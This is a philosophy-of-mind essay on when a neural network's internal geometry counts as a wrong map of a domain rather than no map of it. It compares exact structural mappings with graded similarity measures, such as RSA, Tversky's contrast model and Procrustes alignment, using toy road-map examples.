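# Degrees of structural similarity and the line between misrepresentation and no representation in neural networks

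## Structural representation and the problem of the bad map

Structural representation is representation by means of shared structure. A road map represents a region partly because the distances between its dots mirror those between the region's towns. Philosophers of science apply the idea to scientific models, and philosophers of mind apply it to states of brains and artificial neural networks. In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga roughly defines a structural representation as a mechanism that accomplishes some task by using a structural correspondence between a set of vehicles and a target domain.

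Structural matching comes in degrees. If a network's internal states match a domain poorly, the network may misrepresent the domain or not represent it at all, and we can't tell which from a low match score alone.

### From paper to activation space

Ashby, Norton and Corby are three imaginary towns. Norton is 30 km from Ashby and 40 km from Corby, and Ashby and Corby are 50 km apart. On a paper map with a scale of one centimetre to ten kilometres, the corresponding dots are 3, 4 and 5 cm apart.

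The *vehicle* is the physical or computational state that does the representing, here the sheet with its dots. The *domain* is a set of things in the world and the relations among them, here the towns and the distances between them. A *structural correspondence* pairs dots with towns so that relations among the dots mirror relations among the towns. Norton's dot is nearer to Ashby's than Corby's is, and Norton is nearer to Ashby than Corby is. The pairing may leave a lot out, and formal versions of the idea differ on how much it may omit. The relations on the two sides can also differ in kind. In an example from Facchin's *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, darker colour on ocean charts corresponds to deeper water.

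The *target* is whatever the vehicle is supposed to represent, however well or badly it does so. The *content* is the way the target would have to be for the vehicle to be accurate. Suppose a printer swaps the labels "Norton" and "Corby" on the map. The map's target is still the three towns, but its content now includes Corby being closer to Ashby than Norton is, which is false.

A neural network can have a map in the same sense, even if nothing in the machine is laid out like the countryside. Each unit in a layer takes a numerical value when the network processes an input. Those values are the coordinates of a point, and the space of all such possible points is the layer's *activation space*. Suppose a layer has just two units, and the name "Ashby" puts it in the state (0.1, 0.1), "Norton" in (0.4, 0.1) and "Corby" in (0.4, 0.5). The distances between these points are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, in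 the same proportions as the lengths of the roads. The vehicles are now patterns of activation. Real layers often have thousands of units, but distance works the same way in them.

It matters how the network uses these points. Artiga points out that someone driving from Paris to Berlin with a map of Europe relies on the distances and connections between the dots, as well as on which city each dot corresponds to. A network that used its three patterns only to tell the towns apart would not benefit from their arrangement.

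### What a map does for its user

Structural likeness can arise by chance. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and meant nothing by its walk, and Putnam concluded that the trail is not a picture of him. Most accounts of structural representation therefore require more than likeness.

The best-known list of further conditions comes from Gładziejewski (2015), in *Predictive coding and representationalism*, who started from what paper maps do for their users. He was answering the philosopher William Ramsey's challenge that anyone who calls an inner state a representation should show that it does a representation's job and does not merely pass a cause along. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, applies the list to the parts of a mechanism,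 using the example of a toy car that has to get through an S-shaped track. Inside the car, a rudder runs along an S-shaped groove and turns the steering wheel.

1. Similarity: the groove has the shape of the track, and the car's success depends on this. Change the shape of either one and the car hits the wall.
2. Action guidance: the groove steers. It does so through another part, the steering wheel, which Gładziejewski calls the consumer of the representation.
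3. Use away from the target: neither the groove nor the steering wheel is in causal contact with the track. That is a weak form of detachment, since the car as a whole is still on the track. A car that first ran a miniature of itself through miniature tracks, to choose a groove before setting off, would have the strong form.
4. Detectable error: the system can register that its map is wrong. It does not need to compare map and track from above. Sensors on the sides can count bumps, and after a certain number the car stops and picks another groove. Or the car can predict its distance from the walls and check the prediction against what the sensors report.

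The last two conditions rule out cases like a key, which opens a lock only if its shape fits but which nobody thinks represents the lock. Gładziejewski offers the four conditions as jointly sufficient but declines to call them a definition, so a state that fails one of them might still represent on some other ground. Facchin distinguishes the question of why a state represents anything at all (the status question) from the question of why it represents one target rather than another (the content question). He reads the four conditions as an answer to the status question.

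The similarity condition is ambiguous. It could require that the vehicle resemble its target, or only that the vehicle's success *depend* on resembling the target. An outdated map meets the second requirement but not the first. Gładziejewski's wording supports both readings. In the paper on predictive coding, he writes that structural representations represent in virtue of sharing structure with their targets "to at least some degree", which seems to require actual resemblance. But in the paper on mechanisms, when he replies to the objection that resemblance is symmetric and representation is not, he requires only that the vehicle's proper functioning depend on whether it resembles something else in structure.

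### Accurate, wrong, or not a map of this domain

One can reach three verdicts on an internal map, and the towns will do to show them.

The network with distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 has an accurate map, provided it uses the distances. A map can be accurate without including every detail. Gładziejewski notes that an architect planning a housing estate needs a much finer map than a tourist, and the extra detail would only get in the tourist's way.

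Suppose another network learned its geography from a faulty gazetteer that swapped the positions of Norton and Corby. The network uses its town patterns to plan routes. It places Norton at (0.4, 0.5) and Corby at (0.4, 0.1), so Ashby and Norton are 0.5 apart when they should be the closest pair, and Ashby and Corby are 0.3 apart when they should be the farthest. We would naturally say that this network has a map of the three towns and that the map is wrong.

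The last network learned only to complete half-erased names, and its patterns reflect spelling. "Ashby" and "Corby" share an ending, so their points are close together (0.3). "Norton" and "Corby" share two letters in the middle and are a little farther apart (0.4). "Ashby" and "Norton" have no letter in common and are the farthest apart (0.5). If its patterns map anything, they map spelling, so this network has no map of the region, not even a wrong one.

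The gazetteer network and the spelling network have exactly the same distances among their three points, so any measure based only on those distances will give them the same score for match with the terrain. The degree of match therefore can't explain why one of them misrepresents the terrain and the other doesn't represent it at all.

Someone can fail by misusing an accurate map. Gładziejewski describes a walker with an accurate map of New York who believes she is in Upper Manhattan when she is in Brooklyn. She will get lost just as surely as someone with a bad map, and we can't tell from her getting lost whether the map is wrong or she is wrong about where she is. Pero and Suárez, in *Varieties of Misrepresentation and Homomorphism*, make a related distinction between a scientific model that is inaccurate about its own target and one that someone has applied to the wrong target. A network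 can also fail because it places an input at the wrong point on an accurate map, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that the map is wrong.

### Four premises that do not fit together

The bad map is a problem for theories of structural representation because four claims, each of them plausible, pull against one another.

1. Structural match is part of what makes a vehicle represent a domain.
2. Structural match is also what makes the representation accurate.
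3. So a vehicle that loses match loses accuracy and loses its standing as a representation together.
4. Yet a misrepresentation has to represent its target while failing to match it.

Premise 1 is close to the core of the theory. Writing about scientific models, Poznic formulates a version that similarity theorists would like to keep, on which a vehicle represents a target only if it resembles the target in relevant respects and to a specific degree. Premise 2 is hard to deny for maps, because a map is better the more closely it resembles its terrain, up to the limits of what a user can handle.

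Premise 3 seems to follow, and it is the objection that critics raise. Pero and Suárez argue that, on structural accounts, the conditions for representing accurately are the same as the conditions for representing at all. This consequence is most extreme if the account requires an exact match, because then even the slightest error means that there is no representation.

Premise 4 comes from the ordinary idea of error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) requires any theory in the field to count an inaccurate representation as a misrepresentation rather than a non-representation. For example, J. J. Thomson's model of the atom was inaccurate but was still a model of the atom.

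Treating match as a matter of degree helps somewhat. Suppose that a map must match half of a domain's structure to represent it and all of that structure to be fully accurate (the figure of one half is arbitrary). Every map between the two marks then represents its terrain with some error, as premise 4 requires. But a map below the halfway mark doesn't represent the terrain at all, so it can't be wrong about it, and a cartographer could escape the charge of error by making the map worse. That is an odd result, and it means that the badly wrong maps, which people most want to call wrong, don't count as wrong.

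The philosopher Ronald Giere proposed a well-known solution for scientific models: scientists hypothesize that a model resembles its target in certain respects, and the model misrepresents the target if the hypothesis is false. The drawback, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, is that the scientist's intention now makes the model a representation, and similarity only measures how good it is. It is not obvious what could play the role of that intention inside a neural network, where no scientist proposes hypotheses about what each pattern stands for.

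The views that the following sections take up each give way at a different point:

- Accounts built on weaker forms of matching revise premise 1, because they ask so little match of a vehicle that many flawed ones still qualify.
- Threshold views, which include the thesis that Poznic formulates, revise premise 3 by setting the bar for representing lower than the bar for accuracy.
- If something other than match fixes the target, premise 1 is false, and Suárez (2003), in *Scientific Representation*, argues along these lines that similarity is a common means of representing but no part of what representing consists in.
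- Use-based views put reliance on match in the place of match itself in premise 1; for Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, similarity is the "fuel of success", and an engine that has run dry still depends on fuel.
- Another response keeps premise 3 and denies that premise 4 covers the case, on the ground that a bad map of one domain is really a good map of another.
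- Views that take the structure apart revise premise 3, so that a mismatch in one region of a map costs accuracy there while the rest of the map keeps it tied to the domain.
- Graded views revise premise 4, because on them representing itself fades, and a terrible map represents its terrain only slightly.

### Why the verdict matters for claims about world models

Researchers who say that a network "has a world model" usually mean that its internal states mirror the relations among things in some domain, and that the network uses those states to produce its outputs. Finding a poor match when testing for such a structure does not show that the network has no world model, as the gazetteer network illustrates.

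The same mistake can arise with single concepts. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue for interpretability researchers, argues that correlation alone leaves no room for error. The example is a network with an activation vector for horses that sometimes also becomes active for a cow at night. This vector is an indicator, meaning that if it represents anything, it does so by reliably occurring when some condition holds, whatever its relations to other states. A researcher looking for a vector that is active if and only if horses are present will either miss this one or label it "horse, or cow at night", in which case the network was never wrong. One commenter replies that the network is mistaken about the cow if the active vector leads it to make bad predictions, for instance about what a flashlight would reveal.

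That suggestion carries over to maps fairly well. The gazetteer network should make errors that fit together. It will overestimate the drive from Ashby to Norton, underestimate the drive from Ashby to Corby, and get the drive from Norton to Corby right, and all three answers will agree with a single layout in which Norton and Corby have changed places. An observer who worked out the layout could predict the network's answers to new questions. The spelling network has no such layout. If someone trained it to answer a few questions about distance by rote, each answer might be right or wrong, and there would be no reason to expect the answers to fit on a single map.

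The two networks also differ in how they can be repaired. Swapping the patterns for Norton and Corby in the gazetteer network immediately corrects every route that depends on them. The same swap in the spelling network would also produce a perfect match with the terrain, but it would only make the network worse at completing names. Anyone who wanted it to plan routes would still have to train it on geography from the start.

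## Exact structural matching and its weaker forms

The worry that a misrepresentation is no representation at all is most serious if the match between vehicle and domain has to be exact. Logicians have a precise notion of exact match and several looser ones. Pero and Suárez recount how philosophers who think representation consists in shared structure have moved step by step from the exact notion to the looser ones, because of cases where a model represents something without matching it exactly.

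### Structures and mappings

A *relational structure* is a set of individuals with some relations among them. Suppose roads join town A to B, B to C and C to D, and there is no railway. The individuals are the four towns. The relation "road" is the list of pairs of towns that a road joins directly, and the relation "railway" is an empty list. A map of the area is a second structure. Its individuals are four dots, a, b, c and d, and its relations are "solid line" and "hatched line", which correspond to "road" and "railway".

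A *mapping* f gives each town exactly one dot, so that f(A) = a, f(B) = b and so on. Write R for a relation among the towns and R′ for the corresponding relation among the dots. Bartels (2006), in *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, relies on three conditions, which Pero and Suárez write out as formulas. For relations between two things at a time, they are:

- *Completeness*: if R(x, y), then R′(f(x), f(y)). Every road has a line on the map.
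- *Faithfulness*: if R′(f(x), f(y)), then R(x, y). Every line on the map stands for a road that exists.
- *Surjectivity*: for every dot p there is a town x such that f(x) = p. No dot lacks a town.

There is also *injectivity*, which means that no two towns share a dot.

An *isomorphism* satisfies all four conditions, so two isomorphic structures are identical in their relations. In the textbook sense, a *homomorphism* has to satisfy only completeness. A homomorphic map may therefore have dots that stand for no town, use one dot for two towns, and show roads that do not exist.

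Bartels uses "homomorphism" for something stronger, a mapping that is complete, faithful and surjective. Pero and Suárez call this an *epimorphism* (most textbooks use that word for any surjective homomorphism). It differs from an isomorphism only in that towns with exactly the same connections may share a dot. No two of our four towns have the same connections. If we added a fifth town, E, connected only to B, it could share a dot with A, which is also connected only to B.

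Many cognitive scientists start from a definition close to completeness. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* traces it to the psychologist Randy Gallistel, who in 1990 required that every relation between entities in the represented system have "a corresponding relation between their representatives in the representing system". On a strict reading, a map that leaves out one road doesn't meet this requirement.

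Each of these conditions holds or fails for a particular mapping. Whether *some* mapping satisfies them is usually a much less interesting question. The gazetteer network and the spelling network are both isomorphic to the terrain if we pair the Norton pattern with the town of Corby and the Corby pattern with the town of Norton. Homomorphisms are even easier to find. If we map towns A and C to dot a, and B and D to dot b, every road in our four-town terrain maps to the line a–b. So there is a homomorphism from this terrain to any map with at least one solid line.

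A theory of representation therefore has to fix the pairing by something other than the match itself, such as which town's name produces which pattern. Bartels likewise leaves the choice of a vehicle's target to a separate causal or intentional mechanism. On a labelled map of the four towns, the labels fix the pairing.

### Three bad maps

Pero and Suárez sort inaccurate models into three kinds. A model *abstracts* if it leaves out something true of the target, so R(x, y) holds but R′(f(x), f(y)) does not. It *pretends* if it adds something false, so R′(f(x), f(y)) holds but R(x, y) does not. It *simulates* if it omits one relation and adds another for the same individuals. The maps of the four towns below illustrate each kind of error.

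| Map | Solid lines (roads) | Hatched lines (railways) | Error | Complete? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short map | a–b, b–c | none | abstraction | no | yes |
| Ring map | a–b, b–c, c–d, a–d | none | pretence | yes | no |
| Railway map | a–b, b–c | c–d | simulation | no | no |

A driver using the short map stops at C because the map omits the road beyond it. With the ring map, she looks for a direct road from A to D that doesn't exist. With the railway map, she waits at C for a train because the map shows the road beyond C as a railway. All three maps have exactly one dot per town, so they satisfy injectivity and surjectivity, and their only errors are in the lines.

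None of the three is isomorphic to the terrain under its labels, but the ring map is a homomorphic image of it. It therefore also illustrates a technical point on which Pero and Suárez correct Bartels, namely that a homomorphic image need not be faithful. (The example that Pero and Suárez themselves give in a note does not quite work, because it contains a related pair whose images are not related in the corresponding way, so it isn't complete.)

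Scientific models make these errors too. Pero and Suárez's main case is the model of a gas as a box of billiard balls, which the philosopher Mary Hesse made famous. Billiard balls are hard and shiny and gas molecules are neither, so the model pretends. Gases conduct heat and expand freely into empty space, and nothing in a system of colliding balls corresponds to either, so the model abstracts. Viscosity is the worst case, because the model leaves out the real dependence and adds a false one, as the railway map does with the road from C to D. In the model, viscosity depends on the size and shape of the container, but in experiments on a given gas it depends only on density and temperature. Pero and Suárez conclude that most scientific models, and probably all, abstract, while many pretend and some simulate. A theory of representation that doesn't allow for these errors would therefore exclude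 most scientific models.

### Bartels's weakened conditions

In its strict form, Bartels's account allows none of the three errors. He suggests relaxing two of the conditions to cover representations that work imperfectly.

The relaxed form of faithfulness, which he calls minimal fidelity, applies where several towns share a dot. A line need only stand for a real road between at least one pair of the towns at its ends. Suppose a coarse map merges C and D into a single dot x, and there is a road from B to C but none from B to D. The line b–x satisfies minimal fidelity, even though it also implies a road from B to D.

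The ring map still fails minimal fidelity. Dot a represents only town A and dot d only town D, so the line a–d is correct only if a road joins those two towns, and none does. Pero and Suárez note that the relaxed condition is equivalent to the original one whenever each individual has its own image. Minimal fidelity therefore allows errors that come from lumping things together, but not the error of drawing a road that doesn't exist.

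The relaxed form of completeness allows the map to lose a whole relation, as when a road map leaves out the railways, or particular pairs, as when the short map leaves out C–D. Bartels accepts that the more a map loses, the poorer its content becomes, and adds, "In an extreme case, no content will be left."

### The proof

Pero and Suárez argue that no mapping which still transfers structure has room for all three errors. The steps are short.

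1. Completeness is the conditional "if R, then R′". This is equivalent to "either not R, or R′".
2. The negation of that is "R and not R′", which is the definition of abstraction. So a mapping is complete exactly when the map abstracts nothing.
3. By the same reasoning, faithfulness is the negation of "R′ and not R", which is pretence. So a mapping is faithful exactly when the map pretends nothing.
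4. Simulation contains an abstraction and a pretence, so a map that simulates breaks both conditions.
5. Isomorphism, epimorphism and homomorphism all require completeness. None of them allows abstraction, and so none of them allows simulation either.

Pretence fares a little better, as the table shows.

| Mapping | Abstraction | Pretence | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphism | no | yes | no |
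| Epimorphism | no | no | no |
| Epimorphism with minimal fidelity | no | only where individuals share an image | no |
| Isomorphism | no | no | no |
| Isomorphism with minimal fidelity | no | no | no |

The last row differs from Pero and Suárez's summary table, which has a "yes" under abstraction for isomorphism with minimal fidelity. That entry appears in both the preprint and the published version, but it has to be a slip. The mapping is complete, completeness excludes abstraction, and Pero and Suárez draw this conclusion a page earlier in both versions. The last two rows describe the same mapping, since minimal fidelity makes no difference when no two individuals share an image. Correcting the entry makes the result slightly stronger.

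This proof follows mostly from its definitions, because abstraction is defined as a failure of completeness. The important question is whether a structural theory must require completeness, and for which relations.

A defender of the theory can deal with some omissions by choosing how to describe the terrain's structure. A referee for Pero and Suárez's paper objected that a gas is not a set with labelled relations. Pero and Suárez agree that a physical thing has a structure only under a description, and that many descriptions fit. So a road map that omits the colours of houses need not be incomplete. We can describe the terrain as a structure of towns and roads, with no relation for colour, and the map may match that structure exactly.

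This doesn't help with the short map, though. To make that map complete, the theorist would have to delete the road C–D from the description of the terrain but keep the other two roads, and the only reason to do so would be that the map lacks C–D. If that reason were enough, a theorist could make any incomplete map complete. So the result still holds in the most important case, where a map shows relations of a certain kind but misses some of them.

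### Whether weakened completeness is a condition

The result also depends on Pero and Suárez rejecting weakened completeness. If they accepted it, an epimorphism with weakened completeness would allow the short map. They reject it because it permits the loss of any number of relations, even all of them, and so is no condition at all.

A sheet of paper with four labelled dots and no lines illustrates their point. It preserves none of the roads, which weakened completeness permits, and it is perfectly faithful because it has no lines that could be false. Each town has its own dot, and there are no extra dots. The sheet therefore meets every condition that Bartels keeps, and it would still meet them if the roads ran in any other pattern. So meeting these conditions can't be what makes the short map a map of these roads.

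Pero and Suárez add that once the transfer of structure is restricted to some individuals or relations, f is no longer a well-defined function or a proper morphism. This seems overstated, since the short map is exactly isomorphic to the terrain minus one road, and that isomorphism is a well-defined function.

The more serious problem is that Bartels sets no minimum. He could, for example, require a map to preserve at least two-thirds of the roads, so that the short map would qualify and the blank sheet would not. But nothing in the theory of mappings favours two-thirds over one-half or nine-tenths. Bartels also treats representation as a matter of degree when he describes content as becoming poorer, and a mapping that either exists or doesn't cannot account for those degrees.

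Even if he relaxed both conditions at once, the railway map would still not qualify. Its hatched line joins two dots that each correspond to one town, but no railway joins those towns, so the map fails minimal fidelity. The only structural condition it can satisfy is a homomorphism with weakened completeness, which imposes no constraint.

### Partial isomorphism

Pero and Suárez test homomorphism, epimorphism and isomorphism. They mention partial isomorphism as one stage in the history of structural accounts, but their proof does not cover it. The logician Newton da Costa and the philosopher Steven French developed the idea behind partial isomorphism. *On Representing the Relationship between the Mathematical and the Empirical* (Bueno, French and Ladyman, 2002) sets out the definitions.

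In an ordinary structure, two dots either have a line between them or they don't, so a missing line represents the absence of a road. In a *partial structure*, each relation R divides all the pairs into three lists: R₁ contains the pairs that definitely stand in the relation, R₂ the pairs that definitely do not, and R₃ the pairs for which the matter is open. A map could show R₃ by shading unsurveyed areas grey.

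A *partial isomorphism* is a one-to-one mapping, with nothing left over on either side, such that

- R₁(x, y) if and only if R′₁(f(x), f(y)), and
- R₂(x, y) if and only if R′₂(f(x), f(y)).

Even if the short map shades the stretch between c and d instead of denying that there is a road, it is not partially isomorphic to the terrain. Every pair is on exactly one of the three lists, so if the first two lists match, the third must match as well, and a gap on one side must also be a gap on the other. The road from C to D definitely exists, so the terrain has no gap there. The shaded map is partially isomorphic only to a description of the terrain that leaves C–D open too.

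That suits how Bueno and colleagues use the definition, which is to compare one incomplete body of information with another, such as a theoretical model with a model of some data. The definition is less useful for judging whether a vehicle represents the world correctly, because the world has no gaps where our information is incomplete.

Isomorphism requires both structures to have the same number of individuals, which models and data seldom have, so Bueno and colleagues introduce a second, better notion. A *partial homomorphism* runs only one way: if R₁(x, y) then R′₁(f(x), f(y)), and if R₂(x, y) then R′₂(f(x), f(y)). If the mapping runs from the map to the terrain, everything definite on the map has to be right, but the shaded pairs can turn out either way, so the shaded short map passes. The partial approach therefore escapes part of Pero and Suárez's result, because it distinguishes leaving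 a relation unspecified from denying it, and a vehicle can leave something unspecified and still match.

Partial mapping does not solve the remaining problems. The ring map lists the pair a–d as a definite road, while the terrain lists A–D as a definite non-road, so no partial mapping in either direction can respect the labels. The railway map fails for the same reason because of its hatched line. Moving the offending line to the open list would remove the error rather than accommodate it, because the map would no longer show a road from A to D.

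French (2003), in *A Model-Theoretic Account of Representation*, goes further and argues that partial isomorphisms can handle pictures that add features their subjects lack, as well as pictures that leave features out. His examples come from the philosopher Malcolm Budd. A black-and-white drawing leaves its subject's colour indefinite rather than depicting the subject as colourless. Cross-hatching adds lines that the subject doesn't have, but viewers do not take the subject to be covered in lines.

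Both examples are convincing, but neither is a case of error, because viewers know which marks to ignore. (The shine of the billiard balls is arguably another feature people know to ignore, which makes it Pero and Suárez's weakest example of pretence.) The driver with the ring map, however, is misled by the line from a to d because she takes it for a road, as she should.

French treats Niels Bohr's model of the atom in a similar way. The model combined classical and quantum physics inconsistently, and French puts its "stationary states" on the open list because nobody at the time understood them properly. This is a reasonable account of what physicists did not yet know, but it does not account for what a model gets wrong.

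The open list is useful for discovery. Bueno and colleagues cite Paul Dirac's relativistic equation for the electron, whose mathematics had more structure than the known physics required. Physicists interpreted the surplus first as protons and later as positrons. If they had classed all extra structure as a pretence from the start, they would have missed the prediction of a new particle. But Dirac's surplus led to a discovery because it corresponded to something, which A–D does not.

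Partial mappings have the same problem as weakened completeness. A map with shading over every pair specifies nothing definite, so it is partially homomorphic to any terrain with at least one town, whatever its roads. Critics had already objected that isomorphisms are too easy to find, since anyone free to choose the relations can find one between any two sets of the same size. Bueno and colleagues accept that there are more partial isomorphisms than full ones between two structures, but they answer that scientists' aims and rules of thumb determine which mappings are appropriate. That answer has the same drawback as Giere's appeal to scientists' hypotheses, since a neural network has no scientist inside it.

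The philosopher Sebastian Lutz also doubts that anyone has really used the formalism. In a seminar abstract on Stockholm University's website, he argues that all the alleged applications rest on loose paraphrases in ordinary language, and that the definitions are so unwieldy in practice that they lose any advantage over standard structures. Even in the four-town example, which is small enough to work through by hand, the definition of partial isomorphism excludes a case that its informal gloss (two models "share" parts of their structure) suggests it should include.

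### A map that is mostly right

Suppose a county has a thousand roads and there are three maps of it. The first omits one road and is otherwise perfect. The second shows labelled dots with no lines. The third has a line between every pair of dots. The third map is complete, since every real road has its line, and so it is a homomorphic image of the county. The second is faithful, since it has no lines that fail to match a road. The first is also faithful, but it is not complete. An account that makes homomorphism necessary for representing would therefore accept the third map, which is useless to drivers, and reject the first, which is the most useful of the three.

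So we can't use an all-or-nothing mapping to show that a map is mostly right, or to rank two maps that both fail, even if one has a single error and the other has a thousand.

Exact matching is also good for locating errors and identifying their kind. Once the labels fix the pairing, we can list which pairs break completeness and which break faithfulness. The difference matters to a user, because omitted roads lead to needless detours and invented ones lead to dead ends. We can also ask how much of a map is exactly right. If we ignore town D and its dot, the short map, the ring map and the railway map all become isomorphic to the rest of the terrain. Each is thus an exact map of most of the area and wrong about one place. That is probably the most favourable result exact matching can give for a flawed map, but it does not establish how large the matching part has to be before the whole counts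 as a map of the terrain.

Activation spaces are harder to judge than road maps because distances vary continuously. If we take the earlier network with accurate positions for Ashby, Norton and Corby and move Norton's point slightly, from (0.4, 0.1) to (0.41, 0.1), the distance from Ashby to Norton changes from 0.3 to 0.31. This breaks the isomorphism if the relations we compare are exact proportions between distances. If we compare only the order of the distances by length, the isomorphism still holds, since 0.31 is less than 0.4 and 0.4 is less than 0.5. Whether the network counts as isomorphic therefore depends on which relations we chose to compare before looking at it.

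Requiring a map to preserve only the order of the distances does not solve the problem. Three hundred towns have 44,850 distances between them, and many are nearly equal, so a little noise will put some in the wrong order. Because one reversal is enough to destroy the isomorphism, practically every map that a network learns, including the very good ones, will fail to be isomorphic to its domain.

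## Measuring the degree of match

Exact matching can't rank imperfect maps, so we need scores that fall gradually as a map gets worse. Researchers use many such scores, all of which require the pairing of vehicles with things in the domain to be fixed in advance.

### Counting relations and features

The simplest score is the share of relations that a map preserves. The short map in the four-town example shows two of the three roads, so it scores two-thirds. In *Meaning from matching*, Mamak and Miłkowski (2025) generalise this idea by comparing two ways of sorting things into types, such as the marks on a typed page sorted by shape and the characters in a computer file sorted by letter. The match is perfect if every mark has a given shape exactly when its character is the corresponding letter. A weaker relation, which they call infocorrespondence, requires this only for some of the marks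 and some of the types, and the extent of the partial mapping gives the degree of match. Requiring a match only for "some" is nearly as permissive as Bartels's weakened completeness, so how strict the measure is depends on how we calculate the degree.

The degree of match is hard to measure because simple scores can rate bad maps highly. If we score a map by the share of real roads it shows, false roads don't lower its score, and a map with a line between every two towns scores 100%. We could instead score it by the share of all pairs of towns for which it correctly shows whether a road directly joins them. But if roads directly join 1,000 of the 44,850 pairs among 300 towns, a blank map is right about the other 43,850 and scores 98%.

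The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a measure that avoids both problems because it gives no credit for features that both things lack. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, treats each object as a set of features. If A and B are the feature sets of objects a and b, their similarity is

s(a, b) = θ·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A − B) − β·f(B − A).

The three terms cover the features that a and b share, those that only a has, and those that only b has. The function f measures how much a set of features matters, in the simplest case by counting them, and θ, α and β are weights. Because α and β can differ, a can be more similar to b than b is to a, which is impossible if similarity is a distance between points.

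Weisberg, in *Getting Serious about Similarity*, adapts Tversky's idea to scientific models and turns the difference into a ratio, so that scores run from 0 to 1. For a model with features M and a target with features T, its basic form is

S(M, T) = θ·f(M ∩ T) / [θ·f(M ∩ T) + α·f(M − T) + β·f(T − M)].

Weisberg's full formula counts attributes and mechanisms separately and gives each its own weights.

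If we count roads and railways as features and set all the weights to 1, the short map scores 2/3, the ring map 3/4 and the railway map 1/2. The formula also ranks the county maps sensibly. The map that omits one road out of a thousand scores 0.999, the map with a line between every two dots scores 0.02, and the blank sheet scores 0.

The weights are a choice, though. If we triple the weight on invented features, because dead ends are worse for drivers than detours, the ring map's score drops to 1/2, below the short map's. A modeller's purposes might settle the weights for a scientific model, but for a network we would have to work them out from how it uses its map.

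### Comparing distances

Comparing features suits roads, which either exist or don't, but for activation spaces researchers more often compare distances. The best-known method is *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which comes from neuroscience. Mamak and Miłkowski describe two steps. First, the researcher records the response to each item, such as a banana or an armadillo, and calculates how much the responses to each pair of items differ. With n items this gives a table of n(n − 1)/2 numbers. Second, the researcher correlates this table with another one, which may come from a different brain, a network, or people's judgements.

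Neither step requires the two systems to have the same number of units, and rotating or shifting all the points doesn't change the distances. But each entry in the table is a single number, so, as Mamak and Miłkowski point out, RSA discards any structure inside the items, such as how the parts of a banana relate to the whole.

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell applied essentially the same method to artificial networks in 2000, using the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, reviews and repeats their experiments. Their networks learned to sort light spectra into five colours. The distance tables of networks that received inputs in the same format correlated above 0.9 with each other. The tables for the input patterns and the hidden layers correlated at only about 0.2. These networks had therefore rearranged their inputs in much the same way.

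The philosopher Paul Churchland suggested a different formula. For each pair of points, it divides the difference between the two networks' distances by the sum of those distances. It then averages the results over all pairs and subtracts that average from 1, with an optional correction for overall scale. Townsend found that this formula can give very different results from correlation. He trained 105 small networks on each of two sets of face photographs to recognise the people in them, and compared the average position of each person's photographs across networks. Churchland's formula gave average similarities of 0.94 and 0.93, while the correlations were both 0.07.

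Both numbers can be right. Suppose two networks place ten people so that every distance is between 0.95 and 1.05. Churchland's formula then gives at least 0.95, because no two distances differ by more than about a tenth. The correlation depends only on how the distances vary around their average, so it will be close to zero if that variation is unrelated in the two networks. Townsend prefers the correlation, which seems correct for questions about maps. An arrangement in which everyone is about equally far from everyone else would fit any ten distinct people equally well, so we can't learn from it which of them look alike.

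Another approach is to lay one set of points over the other as closely as possible and measure the error that remains. Statisticians call this *Procrustes* alignment. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, define the remaining error as

d = min ‖X − YR‖,

where X and Y list the coordinates of the two sets after each has been centred on its average, and R ranges over all rotations and reflections. The double bars stand for the square root of the summed squared differences. Some versions also allow one set to shrink or grow before the comparison.

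### Two maps that change places

Four towns, A, B, C and D, lie along a straight road at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. Map P puts them at 0, 1, 2 and 9, so the first three are right and D is much too far away. Map Q puts them at 0, 1.6, 1.4 and 3, so both ends are right, but B and C are too close together and in the wrong order.

| Pair | True distance | Map P | Map Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
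| A–C | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| A–D | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| B–C | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B–D | 2 | 8 | 1.4 |
| C–D | 1 | 7 | 1.6 |

P keeps all six order relations (A before B, A before C and so on), while Q gets one wrong. But Q's distances correlate better with the true ones, at 0.73 compared with 0.61 for P. P also matches better by some other scores, and Q by others.

| Score | Map P | Map Q | Better map |
|---|---|---|---|
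| Order relations kept | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | P |
| Each town's two nearest neighbours kept | 0.88 | 0.75 | P |
| Rank correlation of distances | 0.78 | 0.32 | P |
| Pearson correlation of distances | 0.61 | 0.73 | Q |
| Churchland's formula, corrected for scale | 0.66 | 0.75 | Q |
| Error after alignment and rescaling, as a share of the towns' squared spread | 0.22 | 0.14 | Q |

Both correlations in the table count as RSA. Laakso and Cottrell used Pearson's, whereas Gröger and colleagues define RSA with a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances by length. Two researchers could therefore both report an "RSA score" for these maps and disagree about which map is better.

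In the table, P does better if we care about order, and Q does better if we care about amounts. P is therefore more useful for finding out which stop comes next, and Q for working out how much fuel to buy for the whole trip.

This is a problem for any view on which a map must reach some degree of match before it represents its domain. Q passes a cut-off of 0.7 on the Pearson correlation and P fails it, but if the map must preserve every order relation, P passes and Q fails. So a threshold means nothing until we choose a measure, and anyone who defends a threshold has to justify the measure as well as the number.

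Work on real data also gives no reason to expect a universal cut-off. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) directly adjusted synthetic data to maximise its similarity to neural recordings, and found no consistent threshold for a good score, since it depended on both the measure and the dataset. High scores also didn't guarantee that the synthetic data encoded task-relevant information in the way the recordings did. The synthetic data first captured the direction in which the recordings varied most, and some measures gave high scores for this well before the data captured the finer structure.

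### Newman's objection

The complaint that isomorphisms are too easy to find goes back to 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that all we can know of the external world is its structure, and the mathematician Max Newman replied that "Any collection of things can be organised so as to have the structure W", provided it has the right number of members (quoted in Isaac, 2019, *The Allegory of Isomorphism*).

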